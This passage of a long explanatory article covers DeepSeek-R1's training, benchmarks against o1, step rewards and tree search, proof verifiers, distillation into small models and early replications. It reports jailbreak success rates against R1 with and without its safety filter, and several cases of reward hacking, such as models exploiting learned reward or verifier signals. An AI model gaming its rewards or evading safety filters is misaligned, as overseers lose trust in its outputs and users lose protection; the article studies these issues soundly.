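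| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8% | 34.4% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Dev1 was trained from a fresh copy of the base model, not from R1-Zero, so its lower AIME score (59.0%, against R1-Zero's 77.9%) doesn't show that the cold start damaged the model. Dev1 had seen only a few thousand examples and had no reinforcement learning, yet it scored far above the base model's 15.6%. The first reinforcement learning stage then closed most of the gap to R1-Zero.

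Stage 3 was similar. DeepSeek again trained the original base model, this time on responses written by Dev2. The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for Dev2. DeepSeek kept only the correct responses, which probably helped because Dev3 wasn't trained on Dev2's mistakes. R1 has none of R1-Zero's weights and was influenced by it only through text.

By the end of its training, R1 led R1-Zero by only 1.9 points on AIME. The longer pipeline helped more on other tests. R1 solved twice as many of the hard programming problems as R1-Zero, and the last stage alone added 25 points on AlpacaEval. But R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, 71.5% to 75.8%, and on the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad, 78.8% to 88.1%.

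DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a small model. Without it, language mixing got steadily worse during training. The reward kept the language consistent, but the model did slightly worse at programming. R1 still mixes languages at times, according to Nature Asia, and works best in Chinese and English.

The cold-start data also shaped R1's writing style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find the first person more engaging. In the revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid style mainly to its own design choices. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team cut back its anthropomorphic descriptions after comments from Nature's reviewers. Because annotators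 rewrote the examples R1 started from, its musings may not be as spontaneous as they appear.

The final stage brought back learned rewards, which caused a problem DeepSeek had avoided in R1-Zero. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. To disturb the reasoning as little as possible, DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the summary after the chain of thought. It scored harmlessness on the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that learned preferences are safe to add only after rule-based rewards have firmly established the model's reasoning. DeepSeek followed this order but did not test the reverse.

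### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024, which scored somewhat higher than the version announced in September. DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 22% | 75% | 80% |
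| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1's lead on the 2024 AIME is 0.6 points, less than a fifth of one problem, so the two models did about equally well on it. During development, DeepSeek also used AIME as its main validation set, checking results on it to decide what to try next. Choices made this way tend to raise scores on that test even if none of its problems are in the training data.

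Some test questions could also have been in the training data. DeepSeek took its mathematical training problems from competitions held before 2023 and removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question. This filter removed about six million texts from the pre-training data in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that it cannot catch paraphrased questions.

The 2025 AIME is a cleaner comparison because students sat it in February, after R1's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for o1, 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.2 for the average human entrant. R1 scored a few points lower than on the previous year's exam and o1 did not. That would fit with R1's 2024 score being slightly inflated, though the difference is well under one problem. Even if R1 had some help on the older exam, most of its ability carried over to questions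 written after it was trained.

The release announcement described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", which was fair for competition mathematics and programming but generous elsewhere. OpenAI's model had a statistically significant lead on GPQA Diamond, by DeepSeek's own test, and was far ahead on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts more than reasoning. Results on real software tasks were mixed, and DeepSeek said it had so far done little reinforcement learning on them.

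### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "fully open-source" and put it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions. The company released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs. It also changed the terms of its paid service to let customers train other models on R1's responses. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek showed its model's full chain of thought and invited others to learn from it.

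The weights came without the filter that protects DeepSeek's own chat service, where a keyword list flags risky conversations and DeepSeek-V3 then reviews them. The January paper had no safety section, and the revision shows how much work the filter does. DeepSeek put 1,120 risky questions to several models, first as they stood and then combined with jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's refusals. The share of unsafe responses was:

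| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The o1 figures include whatever filters OpenAI runs, so the fair comparison is with R1 and its filter. But anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without the filter, the model in the first row. DeepSeek advises developers to add a similar filter, but the licence doesn't require it.

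"Fully open-source" also overstates what outsiders received. DeepSeek published code for running the models but not for training them, and it did not publish the training data. The revised paper says the supervised and reinforcement learning data are public, but gives only the placeholder "xxx" instead of an address. Reviewers at Nature saw the data as an attachment. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, one of them, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said that the company "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review, but he thought it too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models. Researchers who wanted to check the training had a description of the method and the finished models, but had to supply their own problems and write their own code.

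## Why step rewards and tree search were dropped, and where they returned

DeepSeek tried two more elaborate methods, PRMs and MCTS, before it settled on checking answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes these early trials in an appendix headed "Unsuccessful Attempts". The people running them knew the methods well. Peiyi Wang, the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, is one of two researchers whom *DeepSeek-R1* credits equally with creating R1-Zero. Less than a year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had found that step rewards worked better than outcome rewards.

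### DeepSeek's trials

PRMs score individual steps, which are hard to define in a long chain of thought. In a grade-school problem, each line of arithmetic is a step. A long chain of thought also contains plans, doubts, restatements and half-finished ideas, with no natural divisions between them. Training a PRM also requires labelling each step as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek found that automatic labels might not be good enough and that hand labelling could not scale.

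The appendix's third objection is that using a learned PRM to supply the reward "inevitably" leads to reward hacking. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, for example, a model might pad its working with safe restatements of the problem. DeepSeek could have kept retraining the PRM to catch such tricks, but that would have taken more computing and complicated the whole training process.

The appendix gives no scores for these trials, so outsiders can't tell how badly the PRM did or how soon the model began to exploit it. The paper's example of reward hacking involves the helpfulness model used in R1's last stage. DeepSeek limited learned preference rewards to the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because longer use risked more hacking. That makes the objection credible, but judging helpfulness is a different task from judging mathematical steps. DeepSeek also accepted that PRMs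 are good at picking the best of several responses and at guiding a search, but said that in large-scale reinforcement learning they added too little to justify the extra computation.

For the MCTS trial, DeepSeek prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the search could branch at them. A pre-trained value model guided the search towards answers. DeepSeek then trained both the main model and the value model on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process. AlphaGo had improved through a similar cycle.

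Tree search has far more branches to explore in text than in a board game. A chess position usually allows a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from many thousands and may make hundreds of these choices in one line of reasoning. DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each node, which kept the search manageable but could trap it in a local optimum, a line of working that looks better than its neighbours but does not lead to a good answer.

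The value model was the other weak point. It guides each step of the search, so a poor one leads to poor solutions, which become training data for the next round. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could make fine enough judgements, and much the same difficulty had led it to choose GRPO over PPO. It concluded that search with a pretrained value model can improve answers at test time, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remained a major challenge.

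DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did "not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models". Microsoft's *rStar-Math* had already made this kind of cycle work for four rounds, but its team could check individual mathematical steps by running code, which isn't possible for reasoning in general.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model with a similar design, Kimi k1.5, within days of R1. Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning on text and images, and focused on letting the model write very long responses and on improving the algorithm that updates the weights. It used no MCTS, value model or PRM. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, close to R1's 79.8%.

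Two teams reached o1's level without step rewards or search, which is good evidence that developers don't need them. It is weaker evidence that they don't help, because neither team's result comes from comparing two large training runs that differ only in whether they include a process reward model. Both teams had also seen OpenAI's announcement, so their choices were not fully independent.

### Search inside one response

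R1 still explores alternatives, but within its chain of thought. In a tree search, an outside program stores the partial solutions, scores them and decides which to extend. A reasoning model can write an attempt, check it, find a mistake and start again from an earlier point, all in one continuous text. Its judgement of whether a line of working is promising is part of the same text, and the outcome reward trains that judgement along with everything else, so developers don't have to define a step or build a separate value model.

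In a single chain of thought, the model can also read its failed attempts, and the reason one failed may help with the next. When MCTS abandons a branch and tries another, the model's context usually includes only the steps leading to the new branch. *O1 Replication Journey* had to assemble texts containing failed attempts from search trees, whereas R1-Zero learned to write them because they tended to end in correct answers.

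This kind of reasoning is hard for a PRM to score. A response to the cafeteria problem might begin "23 − 20 = 4", check that 20 + 4 is 24, correct the 4 to 3 and finish with 9. Its outcome reward would be 1. OpenAI's 2023 PRM multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a similar PRM would give the response a very low score because of its first line, even though the model corrected its mistake, as a developer would want. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that a wrong step can be useful because it rules something out.

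DeepSeek measured how much reasoning R1 does on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with a single response, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easier problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A question like "1 + 1 = ?" took fewer than 100. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 of its responses barely raised its score, although together they used more tokens than one response from R1. GPT-4o generates each response independently, so it can't use one to correct mistakes in another.

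Even with long reasoning, R1 sometimes followed a wrong approach to the end of a response, and sampling another response let it start over. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over 64 responses raised its score from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of the 64 was right on 90.0% of the problems. DeepSeek therefore says that voting or Monte Carlo tree search could complement long reasoning.

On that exam's 30 problems, 86.7% is 26 correct and 90.0% is 27, so even a perfect PRM choosing among the 64 responses would have gained only one problem over a simple vote. PRMs had looked most useful for selecting answers from weaker models, which were often right at least once in many attempts but rarely right in most of them.

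### Step rewards without step labels

Cui and colleagues agreed with much of DeepSeek's diagnosis but thought the problems could be fixed. They observed that labelling steps automatically, as in *Math-Shepherd*, takes about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole responses. They also argued that reward hacking happens when the reward model stays fixed while the model it scores changes. Their method, PRIME, updates the reward model throughout training and needs no step labels.

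The judge is a second language model that starts as a copy of the one in training. Call the probability it gives to a response y π_φ(y), and the probability a fixed reference copy gives it π_ref(y). The judge's score for the whole response is:

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

The constant β sets the scale. A standard function converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes that number towards 1 for responses with correct answers and towards 0 for the rest. So far this is an ordinary outcome reward model, trained only on whether answers are right.

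The score can be divided among the tokens of a response. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. PRIME uses each term as that token's reward. With β set to 1, a token with probability 0.4 under the judge and 0.2 under the reference gets a reward of log 2, about +0.69. If the probabilities were swapped, the reward would be −0.69. Tokens that the judge has learned to associate with correct answers get positive rewards, and nobody has to mark where each step ends.

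Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The judge and the reference copy read the responses and supply the token rewards.
3. The answer checks from these same responses update the judge.
4. The training algorithm calculates returns from the token rewards and from the answer checks separately, adds them together and updates the model.

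Cui and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. PRIME used its training samples 2.5 times as efficiently as reinforcement learning from the answer checks alone, and scored 6.9% higher on hard mathematics problems. The finished model also beat Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same base model on several benchmarks, though it was fine-tuned on only 230,000 examples and Alibaba had used 2.5 million. Keeping the judge up to date was essential to the result.

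This answers DeepSeek's objections fairly directly, but at a much smaller scale than R1. After a brief round of SFT, reinforcement learning with both answer checks and token rewards raised the average benchmark score by about 15% (nearly 17%, according to the paper's introduction). The gain over answer checks alone was 6.9%, which suggests that the answer checks contributed more than the token rewards, though the two figures cover different sets of problems. PRIME also needs answer checks because the judge learns from them. It spreads an outcome reward more finely across a response and can't help where there is no outcome to check.

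### Proofs

Ten months after R1's release, DeepSeek returned to mathematical proofs, which it had left out of R1's training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that many mathematical tasks have no final answer for an outcome reward to check. They report that models trained on final answers still write invalid proofs and often judge proofs with obvious gaps to be sound.

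Their solution was to train a model, the verifier, to judge proofs. DeepSeek had avoided this kind of learned reward for reasoning in R1. The verifier reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. It is not a PRM in the usual sense, because it doesn't score each step, but it still has to examine the reasoning because a proof has no separate final answer to check.

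DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of competitions, had one of its models write proofs, and paid experts to score a sample of them. It then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to match the experts' scores. If the expert gave a score of s and the verifier gave s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this scheme, when a proof was marked 0, the verifier could get the full reward by giving the right score, even if the mistake it listed didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the problems listed by the verifier were real and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

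DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs, using GRPO as in R1 but with the verifier supplying the reward. The model had to follow each proof with its own assessment of it. The quality of the proof carried 76% of the reward and the honesty of the assessment 24%. If the format is right and the meta-verifier finds no fault with an honest assessment, the rewards work out like this:

| Proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
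|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

A model that can't find a valid proof does better by admitting it. It does best by finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before finishing, which requires the same checking and backtracking that appeared in R1-Zero.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every complaint. If the meta-verifier upheld enough complaints, the proof received the lowest score the verifier had given it. If it upheld none, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human marking. DeepSeek had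 rejected PRMs partly because keeping one up to date was too much trouble, but it accepted that work here because it had no reward that took less.

Search also returned in a different form. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with 8 analyses, preferably ones that had found faults, and wrote a new proof from every pair. Each round produced 512 new proofs, and the system could run up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. This procedure spends more computing on promising candidates, as MCTS does, but it works with complete proofs, so it doesn't have to judge a partial proof by guessing how it will end.

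The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. Mathematical experts graded the proofs from both contests, so these results are stronger evidence than DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, which DeepSeek's own verifier graded. The model had trained against that line of verifiers and may have learned to produce proofs they score highly. The hardest olympiad problems were still difficult for it.

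A formal language removes the need for a learned judge of correctness. DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Lean defines what a step is, and persuasive but invalid arguments fail the check, so AlphaProof can train on its own successful searches, much as AlphaGo's successors did. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But people had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days to compute. Most of the reasoning people want from a language model cannot be translated into Lean.

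### Short answers and long tasks

DeepSeek found that rewards resisted hacking well when they came from fixed rules or from a language model that compared a response with a known answer. The comparison works best when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence. An outcome reward is therefore enough when the answer is short, somebody already knows it, and the model sometimes finds it. Competition mathematics meets all three conditions, and so does much competitive programming if test cases replace the known answer. Creative writing doesn't, and for tasks like it DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

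Long tasks are harder to train on, even though a program can check the result of many of them. Repaired software, for example, either passes its tests or fails them, but the tests take time to run, which is why DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software for R1. Successes also become rare as tasks get longer. If a task takes 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish the task correctly about 0.6% of the time. It will then learn from only about 9% of GRPO's groups of 16 rollouts, because the rest won't contain a success.

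Even when a group contains a success, an outcome reward doesn't identify which steps in the failed rollouts were wrong. If a failed rollout has 99 sound steps and one bad one, GRPO makes all 100 less probable. Cui and colleagues expect these drawbacks to grow with the number of steps, which is a good reason to think step rewards would help more on long tasks than they did on AIME. Their experiments don't settle this, since they used competition problems in mathematics and programming, which a model can finish in one response.

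## Distilling R1 into small models

Reinforcement learning had failed on DeepSeek's smallest general-purpose models, and R1 itself needs a server full of GPUs to run. To get reasoning models that run on less hardware, DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller open models by fine-tuning them on the roughly 800,000 supervised samples it had already prepared for the third stage of R1's training.

### Six students

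*DeepSeek-R1* gives the exact count as 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens. Nearly half are mathematics, averaging 6,094 tokens, and about a quarter are code, averaging 7,436. The general samples average only 1,420. DeepSeek describes the set as R1's output, but the reasoning samples came from Dev2, the slightly weaker model it had after the first reinforcement learning stage.

Four of the students came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama, Meta's family of open models. DeepSeek trained each for two to three epochs, or passes through the whole dataset. It thought reinforcement learning could raise their scores substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do by itself.

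| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 52.7% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 80.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 80.0% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 86.7% | 57.5% |
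| R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 86.7% | 65.9% |

The smallest student, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. But it scored only half as high on LiveCodeBench, and it trailed on GPQA Diamond, 33.8% to 49.9%. DeepSeek's remark that this student outperforms the best closed models is true only for mathematics, and only if reasoning models like o1 are excluded. The two smallest Qwen students started from base models that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which probably explains some of the imbalance.

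Training a student cost little. A common rule of thumb puts the computing at 6 operations per weight for every token processed, and for the 32-billion-weight student it gives the following estimate:

1. One epoch is 804,745 × 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion. At 2.5 epochs, the student processes about 10.8 billion.
2. The training takes 6 × 32 billion × 10.8 billion operations, or about 2 × 10²¹.
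3. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 5.2 million seconds, or roughly 1,400 hours.

At $2 per GPU-hour, that is a little under $3,000. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the assumed speed could easily be wrong by a third or more. Producing the examples cost more than training this student on them. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create its supervised data, though it could use the same data for R1 and all six students.

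### Imitation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, in the same way as R1-Zero. The run lasted over 10,000 steps, and the model generated 512 responses in each, or more than five million in total.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, pass@1 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
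|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning brought the model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba that scored 50.0% on AIME. Distillation took the same base model 25 points higher than reinforcement learning did, with much less compute. The comparison somewhat understates what reinforcement learning can do, because that run had no cold start, the initial training on a few thousand worked examples that had helped R1 a great deal. It doesn't establish the best score that reinforcement learning could reach at this size. But the gap is a strong argument for distilling whenever a good teacher is available.

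Imitation has the advantage because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the student already writes. Suppose that after making a mistake, a small model writes "Wait" and goes back in about one of every thousand rollouts. Reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit only when one of those rollouts ended in a correct answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the example already contains the "Wait", so training makes it more probable straight away.

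Imitation also gives far more feedback than reinforcement learning. A rollout of 5,355 tokens gets one reward for the whole response, while an example of the same length gives the student a correct next token to learn at every position.

Distillation requires another model to find the solutions first. The 32-billion-parameter student scored just below its main teacher, Dev2, which reached 74.0%. Only the much larger Dev3, trained on the same data, did better than Dev2. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

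### How few examples are enough

Other groups tried distillation with much less data, and one published its results before R1 came out. The NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, described its work in a January 2025 post, *Sky-T1*. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's post-trained version of the 32-billion-weight model, on 17,000 solutions generated by QwQ-32B-Preview. It discarded solutions with wrong answers and used a small OpenAI model to tidy up the rest.

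Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, cut the number of examples to 1,000, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the teacher. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 examples, with solutions from R1, one of its distilled students, another Qwen model and human experts. They compared the result with that of training the same model on OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of R1's solutions to problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles.

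| Model or dataset | Examples | Main teacher | GPU-hours of training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 152 | 43.3% |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7 | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | R1 and others | – | 57.1% |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | R1 | – | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student | 804,745 | Dev2 | about 1,400 (estimate) | 72.6% |

Small differences in the last column mean little. The Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO teams all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the AIME scores they give for it before further training range from 16.5% to 26.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, and each team prompted and sampled the model differently.

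Still, all of these runs raised the score a lot, so a thousand examples can clearly turn this model into a reasoning model of some kind, though they are probably too few to teach it much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues found that only 53.6% of their training solutions were correct, and they kept the wrong ones to convey the process of reasoning. They suggest that pre-training had already exposed the model to plenty of reasoning and that fine-tuning activates it.

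Ye and colleagues make the same argument with better evidence. They trained an older Qwen model, with the same size and architecture but weaker pre-training in mathematics and code, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. When they instead trained the newer model on 100,000 competition problems with conventional worked solutions, its score fell to 6.5%, well below its score before training. So the style of the solutions matters a great deal, and training on many ordinary ones can make a model worse.

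The choice of problems matters too. With 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool, the s1 model scored 36.7% instead of 50.0%. Ye and colleagues had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems and trained a model on each. The model trained on the hardest set, taken from past AIME papers, scored 16 points higher than the one trained on the easiest.

More data may still help. Muennighoff and colleagues got 53.3% when they trained on their full pool of 59,000 examples, close to the 50.0% they got from 1,000. But their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, too wide to show whether the extra data helped. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) disputes LIMO's claim that careful curation beats quantity. In its tests of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, training on less curated OpenThoughts data gave 50–60% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 37–40% for LIMO's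 data. DeepSeek's own student, trained on about 800 times as much data as s1, scores well above all the small-data models. A thousand good examples seem to be enough for a strong base model's initial gains, but further gains take many more.

Smaller students may also need more data. NovaSky tried models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights and saw only modest improvements and a lot of repetitive output. DeepSeek's students of those sizes did well, probably because they trained on nearly fifty times as many examples.

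### What "$50" and "$450" leave out

NovaSky advertised Sky-T1 as costing less than $450 to train. That price covers 19 hours on eight rented GPUs, at about $3 per GPU-hour. A figure of under $50 circulated for s1, which is consistent with its 7 GPU-hours costing about $21 at the same rate. Both prices cover only the final training run.

They leave out the base model, which Alibaba had spent a great deal to pre-train, and LIMO's test with the older Qwen model shows how much the results depend on it. They also leave out the teacher, which another company had already trained to reason, and the work of making the dataset. To get 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini write solutions to 59,000 questions, ran two Qwen models on the questions to find the hard ones, and used a third company's model to grade the Qwen models' answers. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of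 problems and used R1, among other models, to find the ones that even strong reasoning models often got wrong.

Experiments also cost money. Training on all 59,000 examples, which helped show that 1,000 might be enough, took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the publicized run on 1,000 examples. NovaSky's experiments included unsuccessful small models and an early mixture of code and mathematics that lowered its AIME score from 43.3% to 36.7%.

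The prices are accurate for someone who downloads the base model and the finished dataset and repeats the last step. They are a poor guide to the cost of producing the first reasoning model, but they show how cheaply one can be copied once others have paid for its ingredients. This is why developers worry about competitors distilling their models without permission.

### Letting the student write

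The methods so far train a student on text that the teacher wrote. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has had no practice continuing from there, and such mistakes compound over thousands of tokens. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. In the same analogy, reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only whether you won.

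On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes a response, and the teacher reads it and calculates the probability it would have given to each token. The reward for a token is:

log p_teacher − log p_student

Suppose the student is working on the cafeteria problem and writes "23 − 20 = 4". If the student gave the "4" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward for that digit is log(0.01/0.3), about −3.4. If the student had written "3", with a probability of 0.6 from the student and 0.98 from the teacher, the reward would be about +0.5. Training therefore discourages the wrong digit at the point where it appears.

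PRIME's token rewards also come from a ratio of two models' probabilities, but its judge has to be trained on answer checks as the student trains. Here the judge is a teacher model that is already good at the task. Scoring a response is much faster than generating one, and the teacher can score partial responses. In one example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

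Alibaba used the method for the small models in its Qwen3 family, released in April 2025, and called the overall process strong-to-weak distillation. The student first imitated a larger model's responses in the ordinary way. Alibaba then compared two ways of continuing, and Thinking Machines reproduces the results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
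| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores for a tenth of the computing, though, as in DeepSeek's comparison, that doesn't include the computing used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines got a similar result in its own test. It first trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on 400,000 examples from a later OpenThoughts collection, which brought its AIME score to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that continuing with ordinary distillation would have taken 9 times as much computing, or 30 times as much if the teacher's examples had to be generated from scratch. It didn't run that comparison, but extrapolated from a trend that reaching 70% with ordinary distillation would take about two million examples.

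Thinking Machines planned to use a 32-billion-weight teacher but found that an 8-billion-weight one worked slightly better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ordinary distillation, called the small model learnability gap. A strong teacher's reasoning can be too long and complex for a small student, which then learns more from a weaker teacher's shorter reasoning.

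By 2026, developers were also using distillation to train large models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers, each guiding the model's own responses token by token. This approach lets a developer train specialists separately and then combine their skills in one model.

Research has also found limits to distillation. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model into students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights. All of them got better at solving problems, but no student could solve in one attempt what it couldn't already solve in many attempts before training. The smallest also stayed furthest below the teacher. When the students reasoned at length, many lost the tendency to end their reasoning and give an answer. The teacher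 signalled a stop almost only where the student already tended to stop, so a student with few good stopping points had little to learn from.

The teacher may also give a high probability to a wrong solution, or a low one to a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar route. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore brings back the answer check and trains only on responses where the check and the teacher agree.

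Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid service that returns text without the token probabilities this method needs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, therefore ask the teacher only for a written solution. A copy of the student reads the solution and scores the student's unaided attempts. They report improvements even with closed teachers. However, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that letting a model teach itself using extra information, such as a solution, can reduce its accuracy. Across five models that already reasoned at length, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by as much as 17% in relative terms. One possible reason is that a copy that has seen the solution doesn't need to check its work or backtrack, so it gives those steps low scores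 even though a student without the solution still needs them.

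## January to spring 2025: reproducing the reinforcement learning step

Distillation copies an existing reasoning model. To test whether reinforcement learning works as DeepSeek described, other groups had to run it themselves, and the first results appeared within days of R1's release. People used the word "replication" for three kinds of effort: repeating the method on a small task, matching a score that DeepSeek had published, and rebuilding the whole model with public data and code. One group repeated the method on a small task in four days for about $30. Matching a published score took until mid-March. The best-known attempt to rebuild the whole model has completed the first of its three steps.

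### A number game for $30

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, taught a small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to play Countdown. The team, based at the University of California, Berkeley, had put its code online by 24 January. Countdown is a puzzle from a television game show, in which players combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7, 8 and 25, the target is 60, and the model has to use each number once. A program could score three rollouts like this:

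| Final answer | What the program finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25 × 3 − 8 − 7 | Equals 60 and uses each number once | 1 |
| 25 + 8 + 7 + 3 | Equals 43 | 0 |
| 25 + 25 + 7 + 3 | Equals 60, but uses 25 twice and omits 8 | 0 |

The program doesn't need a stored solution, because it can evaluate any expression the model writes. The game also suits trial and error, because a player can try a combination, check the total and try another. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the model had 3 billion weights and learned to check its own answers and search for better ones.

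In Countdown, even a weak model sometimes reaches the target number by luck. That may be why this model improved at the game when DeepSeek's larger 7-billion-parameter model had failed to get better at AIME problems.

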